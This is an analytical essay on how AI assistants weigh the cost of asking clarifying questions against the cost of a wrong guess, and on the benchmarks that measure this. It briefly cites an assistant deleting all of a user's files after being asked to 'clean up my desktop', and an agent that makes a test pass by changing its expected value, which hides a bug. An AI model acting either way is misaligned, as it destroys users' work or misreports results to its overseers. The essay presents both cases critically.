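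The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) illustrated the danger with a similar case. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. "Clean up" can mean either sorting files into folders or throwing them away. To avoid such mistakes, the Spec directed the assistant to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

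Written guidance is weak evidence of what a model will do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec. GPT-5.4 came out before this version, so the tests of it can't show whether the new wording helps. But the February 2025 version already advised models to speak up about ambiguity. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among that version's rules. It was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and more than a year later GPT-5.4 still usually answered first.

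## Weighing the cost of a wrong level against the cost of finding out

Two people who agree on how likely each reading is can still disagree about whether an AI system should act on its best guess or ask, because one has a harmless mistake in mind and the other a serious one. They disagree about how much harm a wrong level would do compared with the inconvenience of a question or a longer answer. Once they have estimated both, choosing a response is mostly arithmetic.

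### The rule

Committing costs nothing extra if the system picks the right reading. If the chosen reading has probability p and a mistake costs E, the expected cost is:

cost of committing = (1 − p) × E

This covers both defaulting to the usual level and inferring the level from context. The two differ only in how the system arrives at a reading and its probability.

Asking interrupts the user every time, at a cost Q. There is also a small chance, e, that the system still gets the level wrong, for example because the user misreads the question:

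cost of asking = Q + e × E

Several readings take time to produce and look through, which costs S, and there is a chance, m, that none of them fits:

cost of offering several = S + m × E

The system should choose the response with the lowest total. Comparing the first two formulas also shows how sure it must be to act without asking:

p > 1 − Q/E − e

### Finding a picture and ordering a part

Suppose that after the tap on the wheel, the system estimates a 55% chance that the tap refers to the car, a 40% chance that it refers to the wheel, and a 5% chance that it refers to something else, such as the hubcap. All the figures in this example are invented.

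For one user searching for images, a wrong result wastes 20 seconds, a question takes 10 seconds to read and answer, and a second row of pictures takes 3 seconds to look over.

Another user restores old cars and sends the same tap and message to an assistant that orders from a scrapyard. The yard sells loose wheels and whole cars to strip for parts. A wrong delivery sets the user back three days, and the user takes about an hour to answer a question. Offering both readings would mean ordering a wheel and a car, then spending a day arranging to return one. In both cases, asking a question still leaves a 2% chance of error.

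| Response | Image search | Order for parts |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the car | 0.45 × 20 = 9 seconds | 0.45 × 72 = 32.4 hours |
| Offer the wheel and the car | 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 4 seconds | 24 + 0.05 × 72 = 27.6 hours |
| Ask | 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 10.4 seconds | 1 + 0.02 × 72 = 2.4 hours |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, but the best response differs. The ordering assistant should ask. Asking would be the worst choice for the image search, which should show wheels and cars.

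The image search can skip the question if it is more than 48% sure of a reading, but the ordering assistant has to be about 97% sure. The earlier message about a cracked rim made the wheel at least 97% likely, which would be just enough for the assistant to order a wheel without asking.

### Where the rule comes from

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea of estimating the value of information before gathering it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the idea to software that has to guess what its user wants. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

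Horvitz started with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Acting can help a user who wants an appointment or bother one who doesn't. The two options are equally good at this probability:

p* = harm of unwanted action / (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

If the harm of a wrong action equals the benefit of a right one, the system should act when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should wait until it is 90% sure. This threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, and falls when the user is in a hurry or has a large screen, where an unwanted window matters less.

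Asking usually falls between acting and doing nothing. An unneeded question bothers the user less than an unwanted appointment, but a user who wants the appointment would rather have it straight away. LookOut therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, acts above the higher one and asks in between. Users could set the thresholds themselves or say how good or bad each outcome would be. A system that has received a request can't sensibly do nothing, so only the threshold between asking and acting applies to the tapped wheel.

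Horvitz's rule treats "asking" as a single option, although some questions are much better than others. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, score each question by the answers it is likely to get:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × usefulness of that answer

Their example is a person on a help forum who can't configure some settings in the operating system Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can answer it and any answer helps. Asking for the make of their wifi card would not help. Asking whether they have one exact version, down to the build number, is also a poor question because the likely answer is "no", which leaves nearly every other version possible.

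Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question someone had asked and its answer, and trained a model on about 62,000 of them. The model ranked ten possible questions for each of 500 unseen posts, and two experts independently chose the best one. The model's top question matched at least one expert's choice 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar network trained without the formula and 17.5% for a random choice. The advantage over other networks disappeared when the researchers excluded the question originally asked about each post. These results modestly support the formula, but the method doesn't consider whether to ask at all.

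In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its best action, and asks only if that improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested it on a guessing game in which a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. They also tested agents that asked questions until their confidence reached a fixed threshold. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 90% when each question deducted 0.01 points, but 50% when it deducted 0.10. A single confidence threshold for every task will therefore be wrong for some of them.

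### Which differences matter

A system can use the same reasoning to decide which levels it needs to tell apart. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (1993), Horvitz and Klein group things by how much a person would lose by confusing them. They contrast this with grouping by similarity, as in Rosch's work on the basic level.

One of their examples is a robot that collects rubbish in a university department. When its designers care mostly about how much rubbish it collects, the method puts classrooms, offices and hallways in one category. After complaints that the robot has interrupted classes, the designers give most of the weight to quietness. The method then groups hallways with stairwells, and classrooms and offices with restrooms, because the new weights change how much it matters if the robot treats one kind of room as another.

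The driver with the cracked rim needs a wheel that fits the car, so two wheels that look identical are not interchangeable if only one fits, while two different designs may be equally good if both do. Someone searching for pictures would group the same wheels by appearance. A system that knows which mistakes matter to the user can ignore the others, so it has fewer interpretations to ask about.

### Too narrow and too broad

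So far, E has been the same whichever way the system errs, but for actions it often depends on the direction of the error. Reading a request too narrowly leaves work undone, while reading it too broadly may lead the system to change things the user never mentioned.

Take the assistant told to "do that again this week", after a Friday when it booked a table, invited three friends and ordered a taxi. If it only books the table and the user meant the whole evening, the user has to ask for the rest. If it repeats everything and the user wanted a quiet dinner for two, three people have received invitations that it can't fully take back. The broader reading is worth acting on only if its probability is above:

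cost of going too broad / (cost of going too broad + cost of going too narrow)

Horvitz's threshold also applies to how much the assistant should do. If unwanted invitations are nine times as bad as missing ones, the assistant needs to be 90% sure that the user meant the whole evening. At 80%, it should still book only the table, even though the user probably wants more, because the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the narrow reading and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the broad one.

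Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the user to find the day. The assistant can book the table and then ask about the friends, because the table is part of both readings. This doesn't work for the scrapyard order, since buying a wheel is not the first step in buying a car.

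Doing less isn't always the safe choice either. If an agent told to "fix this test" changes the expected value when the program is at fault, it hides the bug. If a garage searches too narrowly for cars that might have a dangerous wheel, some of those cars stay on the road, whereas searching too broadly only causes a few unnecessary inspections.

### Acting first and correcting later

Asking a question takes some of every user's time, whereas correcting a mistake takes time only from users the system misunderstood. If mistakes are easy to correct, it can be better to act and let the user object.

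*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that treats a possible correction as information, so the value of acting includes what it could learn if the user objects. The researchers tested it on ambiguous general-knowledge questions with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one version the first answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications overall, counting both questions and corrections, than the other methods tested.

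The simulated users checked every answer, but real users often let mistakes pass. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) analysed 16 people's conversations with a system that gave spoken directions through a virtual city. When the system was unsure what it had heard, it could ask "A red building?" or state its assumption and move on, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" When the stated assumption was wrong, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. Skantze suggests that this was partly because of the system's intonation, and that many users didn't recognise what such short phrases were for.

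Skantze counted the syllables that errors and questions add to a conversation, because the total number spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction. A misheard destination added about 262 syllables, as the user could walk a long way before noticing. On these figures, when the system is less than about 96% sure of a destination, asking about it adds fewer syllables on average than silently accepting it, and stating the assumption never adds the fewest. A misheard "two storey building" added only about 11 syllables, so asking about it was never worthwhile. These were speech recognition errors, but the same calculation applies to choosing a level of abstraction.

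The scrapyard order shows how much depends on the user noticing. Suppose the assistant orders the car and sends a message saying so, and a user who spots a mistake can cancel at a cost of one hour. If c is the share of mistakes that users spot in time, the expected cost in hours is:

0.45 × [c × 1 + (1 − c) × 72]

If users catch only 18% of mistakes, as in Skantze's study, stating the assumption comes to about 27 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for asking. If they catch 95%, it falls to 2 hours, slightly less than asking. The two are equal at about 94%. A designer who prefers stated assumptions for actions where a mistake would waste many hours should measure how often users catch a wrong one.

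### When people ask

People also seem to weigh the odds of a mistake against its cost. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks, and its customers either liked both categories equally or nearly always preferred one. Participants could list everything, list one category, or ask what the customer wanted.

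When the list was long, people asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's preference. Uncertainty made no reliable difference to how often they asked when the list was short, and they listed everything more often instead. This matches the rule, because offering every reading takes little effort when there are few of them.

In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to respond to an instruction in various ways. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet hardly matters, but other scenarios involved serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were much more likely to ask when there were two possibilities instead of one, but a third made no further difference. The seriousness of a mistake also made them more likely to ask, but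 by less.

These were imagined situations with ready-made answers, and the researchers didn't vary the burden of asking. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) observed people making a similar choice in a real game. In their version of Battleship, 42 people played in pairs, and on each turn one player could either ask the partner a yes-or-no question or fire at a square. Pairs that asked more questions aimed better (a correlation of 0.68), though better players may have asked more. Some players asked most of their questions before firing, and others alternated.

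*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) also reports that people vary in when they request clarification, and argues that this limits how well a model can learn when to ask from recorded conversations. Rao and Daumé's experts seldom agreed on the best question, although each usually found the other's choice acceptable. People therefore give a system no single pattern to copy, which is a reason for it to calculate the costs instead.

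### Wrong probabilities and unknown costs

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that readings given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the ordering assistant assigns a 98% probability to the wheel, but such judgements are right only 85% of the time. It will order without asking, based on an estimated average loss of 1.4 hours, when the real figure is 10.8. The same overconfidence in an image search would waste less than 3 seconds. Calibration therefore matters most where mistakes are serious. The models that Dong and colleagues tested were less well calibrated for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals.

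Their agent also did worse than simpler methods when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, so it was still asking questions that lost more points than they gained. Longer reasoning may not fix this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve.

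The costs are even harder to estimate. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is "no obvious common currency" for the two. The scrapyard example avoided this problem by counting everything in hours, although a user might care more about the money or the space a scrap car takes up. A rough ratio is often enough. With the probabilities in that example, asking is better than committing whenever a wrong order is more than about 2.3 times as bad as having to ask, so the designer only has to know that losing three days is worse than losing a few hours by more than that ratio.

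How much delay a question causes also depends on what else the user is doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person who oversees several agents, so that each question can delay the answer to another. They prove that no method that scores each agent's situation separately can always find the best order for the questions. Waiting for an answer also wastes less time if the agent has other work to do, so such an agent may do better to ask early. The scrapyard assistant could compare delivery prices while it waits.

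An agent can also look for the answer itself, for example in the user's previous orders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is there, and a search will find it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance of success falls to 17% for the second search and 10% for the third. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask the user. In simulations with three or four tasks, Wang and colleagues' method reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. However, it assumes that the agents know all these probabilities and that the user's answers are always correct.

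### Users who have not decided

The rule also assumes that one reading is right and that the user knows which. It still works for someone who needs any car-related picture for a slide, because E is then zero.

It fails for the admirer of the parked car, who is still undecided. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the system believes, what it is allowed to do, or how good its options are. If the admirer answers "I'm not sure", the system still has the same two readings and has used up some of the user's patience. Showing wheels and cars side by side could help the admirer form a preference, but the formulas leave out that benefit. They count the second row of pictures only as a burden on the user and a way to avoid a mistake. A system that follows them strictly will show undecided users too few options,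 especially when it is confident about what most people mean.

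## How to evaluate the choice of level

To apply the cost rule, a designer needs to know how often a system picks the wrong level and in which direction it errs. Most tests don't measure this. Many accept only one reading of a request, and those that accept several often ignore how well the system ranks them or whether it should have asked for clarification first.

### One accepted answer

The simplest test compares a system's answer with one reference answer. If the reference answer for a tap on a wheel is "a car", a system that finds wheels scores zero on that request, even if nearly half the people who send it want a wheel.

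Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimated how many questions in four widely used benchmarks are underspecified. They sampled 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and took all 824 from FRAMES. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, classified 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two benchmarks in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored significantly lower on the underspecified questions than on the rest.

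The researchers then had each of these two models rewrite the underspecified questions to make them clear, and had the other model answer the rewritten questions. The table shows F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
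| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Huang and colleagues treat these gains as an upper limit because the rewriting model had access to the reference answer. The rewritten questions share few words with the answers, so the model did not simply copy them, but it could still add details that point to the answer. For example, one question asks for the richest club in "the championship", and the reference answer is Manchester City. A model given that answer can choose a league and year that make it correct. A real user could also name a league and year, but would not choose them to fit an answer.

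The shares of underspecified questions are also rough estimates. Qwen3-4B correctly classified 77% of 150 questions that an expert had checked. If it makes mistakes equally often on clear and underspecified questions, it would wrongly label 23% of questions as underspecified in a benchmark where every question was clear. Mistakes alone could therefore explain the 15.9% for TriviaQA, but not the 53.4% for FRAMES.

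One of the paper's four types of underspecification, "undetermined perspective or granularity", includes the choice of level. Such a question has a clear general meaning, but its answer depends on the viewpoint or the level of detail. The paper's example is the question of when the First World War broke out, which could mean politically or militarily. The researchers counted the underspecified questions in the four benchmarks but didn't separate them by type, so their results don't show how much of the underspecification comes from the choice of level.

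### Partial credit for a near miss

A system that answers "animal" when the right answer is "dog" has made a smaller mistake than one that answers "teapot". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give partial credit for such answers with two measures, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall. Both use a category's ancestor set, which contains the category itself and everything above it in the class hierarchy. If A is the ancestor set of the system's answer and C is that of the correct category, then:

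hierarchical precision = |A ∩ C| / |A|

hierarchical recall = |A ∩ C| / |C|

Precision falls when the answer adds something wrong, and recall falls when it leaves something out. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Take a hierarchy with "animal" at the top, "dog" and "cat" below it, and "dalmatian" below "dog". If "dog" is correct, C is {animal, dog}. The answer "animal" then has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2, because it leaves out "dog". The answer "dalmatian" counts as {animal, dog, dalmatian}, so it has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/3.

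| Answer | Ancestor set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | {animal} | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| "dog" | {animal, dog} | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| "dalmatian" | {animal, dog, dalmatian} | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.80 |
| "cat" | {animal, cat} | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.50 |

Precision and recall together show whether an answer is too broad or too narrow. If the correct answer is "dog", "animal" is too broad and lowers only recall, "dalmatian" is too narrow and lowers only precision, and "cat" lowers both.

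An answer's score depends on how many levels the hierarchy has. If the correct answer is "dog", adding "mammal" between "animal" and "dog" lowers the F1 of "animal" from 0.67 to 0.50 and raises that of "dalmatian" from 0.80 to 0.86, though neither answer has become better or worse. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that even hierarchies made by experts are uneven, and suggest asking experts to weight the steps between levels.

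When eight vision-language models were compared on 6,000 photos from each of two collections, their rankings changed considerably depending on the measure. On photos of plants and animals, LLaVA came last when only exact matches counted, but it had high hierarchical precision because its answers were often broad and seldom wrong. GPT-4 came first on every measure except hierarchical precision and F1, because it gave more specific answers but also more wrong ones than the model that led on those two.

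The evaluation software has to match each free-form answer to a category before scoring it. On 416 answers, the best method chose the same category as a person only 47% of the time, although most of its other choices were close. More fundamentally, the correct label was always the narrowest one available, so no model could lose points for a correct answer that was too specific. That works for "What species is this?", the question asked about the plants and animals, but not for "find me another one of these". The tests by Angheben and colleagues also used very specific labels. A test of level has to count the level the user meant as correct, even when a narrower label exists.

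The formulas give absurd results for parts. In a part-whole hierarchy with "car" above "wheel", a system that delivers a car to a driver who needs a wheel would get a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, even though the car doesn't partly meet the driver's need. Partial credit therefore makes sense only within a class hierarchy, and even there mostly for lists or descriptions, not when the user wants a single thing.

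### Collecting the valid readings

Testing how a system handles a request with several valid readings requires a list of those readings. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) collected such lists in *AmbigQA* for 14,042 questions typed into Google. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they reworded the question to fit each answer, changing as little as possible. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November. For the development and test questions, two people searched separately, and a third checked and combined their work unless the two gave identical answers.

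Some of the questions don't specify whether the answer should be a whole or one of its parts. The answer to "Who sings the song What a Beautiful Name?" could be the group, Hillsong Live, or its lead singer, Brooke Ligertwood.

Two people searched separately for answers to each development and test question, and more than half of these questions had several answers. For the training questions, where only one person searched, the share was 47%, presumably because one person misses more. The number of readings on a list therefore depends partly on how hard people looked. When Min and colleagues compared the two searchers' answers, the F1 was only 60.8%. Agreement on the finished lists was much higher, at 89.0% in a sample of 50.

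Tang and colleagues still found that the lists were often incomplete or wrong, so they compiled 100 questions with more reliable lists. They asked GPT-5.5 for all the plausible answers in one reply, and counted only the valid answers it was able to give. It named exactly the right set for 35% of these questions, compared with 17% of a larger sample that used the original lists. The two samples contain different questions, so the lists may not explain the whole gap, but a model can lose points for finding a reading that the annotators missed.

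With a list of valid readings, a test can measure a response's coverage (the share of them it includes) and its precision (the share of its readings that are valid). Neither measure reflects how many people mean each reading. Suppose that among people who tap the wheel, 55% mean the car, 40% the wheel and 5% the hubcap. A response that offers a wheel and a hubcap has a coverage of 2/3, and one that offers only a car has 1/3. Yet the car satisfies 55% of users, while the wheel and hubcap together satisfy 45%. A better score is the share of people who mean one of the readings in the response. The lists from 2020 can't provide that share, because they treat all the answers to a question as equally plausible.

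### The best of several outputs

If a system produces several outputs, a test can score the one the system ranks first or the one closest to what the user wanted. Mazurowski and colleagues reported both scores for the three masks that Segment Anything draws after a click. They call the score for the closest mask "oracle performance", because choosing that mask requires knowing the right answer. They say this score is biased if the user does nothing after clicking, but realistic if the user can pick one of the three.

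Best-of-three scoring is most biased in favor of a system that can't rank its outputs. Suppose a system responds to every tap on a wheel by outlining the hubcap, the wheel and the car, in random order. If users always mean one of these, its best output is right 100% of the time, but its first is right only a third of the time. A second system returns one outline, which is right 70% of the time. In a photo editor, where the user can pick from three outlines at a glance, the random system is more useful. But an assistant that used it and ordered the first item would be wrong two-thirds of the time, despite the system's perfect best-of-three score.

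If a system is scored only on the best of its outputs, extra outputs can never lower its score, so comparisons are fair only between systems that produce the same number of outputs. Evaluators should also report how often the first output is right and how long people take to find the one they want.

### Whether the system was right to ask

How often a system asks for clarification is a poor measure of whether it asks about the right requests. Suppose 30 of 100 requests leave the level unclear, and two assistants each ask about 30 of the 100. The first asks about exactly the 30 unclear requests, while the second asks about 9 unclear requests and 21 clear ones, which is the average result of choosing requests at random.

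To separate the two, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats each decision to ask as a prediction that the request is underspecified:

precision of asking = underspecified requests asked about / all requests asked about

recall of asking = underspecified requests asked about / all underspecified requests

The first assistant scores 100% on both measures and the second scores 30% on both. The paper also reports accuracy, the share of all requests decided correctly, but this can mislead when few requests are open. If only 5 in 100 requests are open, an assistant that never asks is 95% accurate.

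Agents that operate a phone for the user tend to ask too few questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of these agents, the best recall was 44.3%, and precision ranged from 60% to 77%. Adding a separate clarification phase raised recall and helped the agents complete more tasks, but it lowered precision. The benchmark separates details that the agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. A test of how a system chooses the level needs the same distinction, since an earlier message may already have settled the level.

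Large tasks can contain several gaps, each needing its own question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. They score agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that were relevant) and recall (the share of gaps resolved). An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. On the database tasks, 54% of each model's questions were relevant for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 resolved 23% of the gaps and Claude 61%. Given three attempts, GPT-5.4 solved 17% of these tasks and Claude 39%. With all the information from the start, both solved more than 85%.

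Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which won't suit every product. In the scrapyard example, failing to ask a needed question can do far more harm than asking a needless one.

Trinh and colleagues point out another weakness of tests that score only the finished work. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asked. They reduced this problem by leaving out requirements with so many possible values that a guess is almost never right. That isn't possible for the tapped wheel, where a guess between the wheel and the car will often be right. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests like "find one like this" that depend on what the user's smart glasses can see. In its ambiguous tasks, an agent passes if the right item ends up in the cart, whether or not it asked. If it asks, it receives a prepared reply that settles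 the ambiguity, so "What colour?" would work as well as "The wheel or the car?"

Some tests check the question itself. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports how often an agent that asked something asked the right question, and how often it both asked the right question and then made progress. An agent that asks at ten points, asks the right question at eight of them and makes progress at five of those eight would score 80% and 50%. But an agent that asked one good question and missed every other gap could score 100% on both, so these measures should be reported with recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about. They also don't show whether the agent would have made the same progress without asking. The method behind CLEAT measures this by running the task with and without the question.

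Asking more questions does not always help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 44 users who put the same 74 browser tasks in their own words. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion on these reworded requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, where nine models could choose whether to ask, only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

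### Six simulated users

Whether to keep asking depends on how the user replies. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, combined 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user to make 6,120 short conversations. After a first clarifying question, the simulated user does one of the following:

- gives a precise answer
- gives a vague or partial answer
- changes the subject
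- contradicts themselves
- says something false
- refuses to clarify

The model must then either answer or ask again. The benchmark treats answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct in the other four cases. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose correctly.

| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Refusal | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
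| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8% | 67.7% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same average but opposite faults. Claude asked again in 63% of the conversations where the user had already given a precise answer. Qwen did so in only 6%, but it answered too early after about a third of the vague replies. These models are old now, but evaluations still need to report the two kinds of error separately.

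Luo and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer too early, and increasingly so as a conversation gets longer. Their figures don't support the claim about longer conversations well. GPT-4.1, for example, falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. But 56.9% is within a point of 77.7% multiplied by 72.1%, the model's average in the table above, and the same calculation is as close for all ten models. The second-turn figure therefore seems to count only conversations in which the model got both turns right. Such a figure has to fall as turns are added, even if the model's judgement stays equally good.

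The benchmark also divides its requests into 12 types of ambiguity, including unclear scope. On the first turn, the ten models made the correct choice for an average of 54% of the requests with unclear scope, the lowest of any type, compared with 77% overall. This seems to agree with Su and Cardie's finding that models overlook scope. However, the paper's example of unclear scope is "Tell me about quantum computing", and many people who write that would be happy with a short overview, which the test counts as a mistake. Every request in the collection is ambiguous, so a model that always began with a question would get a perfect score on the first turn.

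### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make large tests affordable, but they don't write like people. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in an existing benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and their first messages were more complete. That last difference matters most for testing the choice of level, because a simulated user who writes "find me another wheel like this one" has removed the ambiguity that the test is supposed to measure.

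Simulated users' satisfaction ratings can also mislead. Among 800 runs in which an agent failed to carry out an action correctly, the simulated users considered 56% finished when the agent reported back, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the website. Automatic checks sometimes record a failure when the agent did what the user wanted. In 11% of the runs that scored worse than the original instruction, the checker recorded a failure after the agent stopped before the last step because the user wanted to review a draft or finish the job personally.

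### A test for the tapped wheel

A test of levels can avoid many of these problems by using matched items, in which the photo, the tap and the words stay the same and only the context changes. Here is one set:

| Earlier message from the user | What "find me another one of these" means |
|---|---|
| "I cracked a rim this morning." | A wheel |
| "I rented exactly this model and want to buy one." | A car of this model |
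| "I'm collecting pictures of cars, any kind will do." | Any car |
| None | Open |

A system that always looks for any car gets only one of the first three versions right. The test can give credit for a set only if the system gets all three right, which also means lucky guesses rarely earn credit. A system that picks at random among three readings would get all three right in 1 of 27 sets, or about 4%. Because the context already settles the level in these three versions, they also show whether the system asks needless questions. Chen and colleagues describe another useful check, which is whether a task can be solved with some of the information removed. If a system chooses the wheel even without the message about the rim, the photo may be a close-up that gives the answer away.

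The reference for the version without an earlier message has to be how often people mean each thing. The most direct way to measure this is to ask real users which thing they meant, just after they send such a request and before they see any results. Asking other people what the sender probably meant is easier, but they can misread the request too. The sample also has to be fairly large. With 100 users, a 55% share for the car has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to be confident that the car is more common than a wheel at 40%. With 400 users, the margin is about 5 points.

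The system's probabilities should match this distribution, but it should not choose each reading as often as users mean it. Suppose again that 55% of users mean the car, 40% the wheel and 5% something else. A system that chooses readings in those proportions is right 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05², or about 47%, of the time. A system that always chooses the car is right 55% of the time.

A table of the results should show which levels the system confuses with one another. The numbers below are invented and represent 100 users who sent the request as their first message.

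| User meant | System found a wheel | Car of this model | Some other car | Some other vehicle | System asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel (40) | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A car of this model (20) | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Any car (35) | 2 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Any vehicle (5) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system chose the exact level 58 times, asked 11 times and chose another level 31 times. Seven of those 31 errors did no harm: three users wanted any car and got this model, and four would have accepted any vehicle, so all seven got something that met their request. Of the 24 harmful errors, 15 confused the wheel with a car and 9 were between levels of the class hierarchy. Better use of the tap might prevent the 15 wheel errors, but better information about what people call things won't.

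The last step is to calculate the average delay per user. With the delays from the earlier image search (20 seconds for a wrong result, 10 for a question), the results in the table average about 5.9 seconds per user, compared with 10.4 if the system had always asked. Showing a row of wheels and a row of cars would have been better than either, at about 3 seconds. With the delays from the scrapyard order (72 hours and one hour), the same results average 17.5 hours per user, compared with 2.4 for always asking. Accuracy is 58% in both cases, so reporting it alone would not show that the system is tolerable for the image search but terrible for the scrapyard order.

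At least some of the test should use real people working on their own tasks, because they can ignore a question, overlook a stated assumption or give up, and each of these should count against the system. Users who haven't decided what they want don't fit into any row of the table, so for them the test can record whether they eventually choose something, how long that takes and whether they are still happy with it a few days later.
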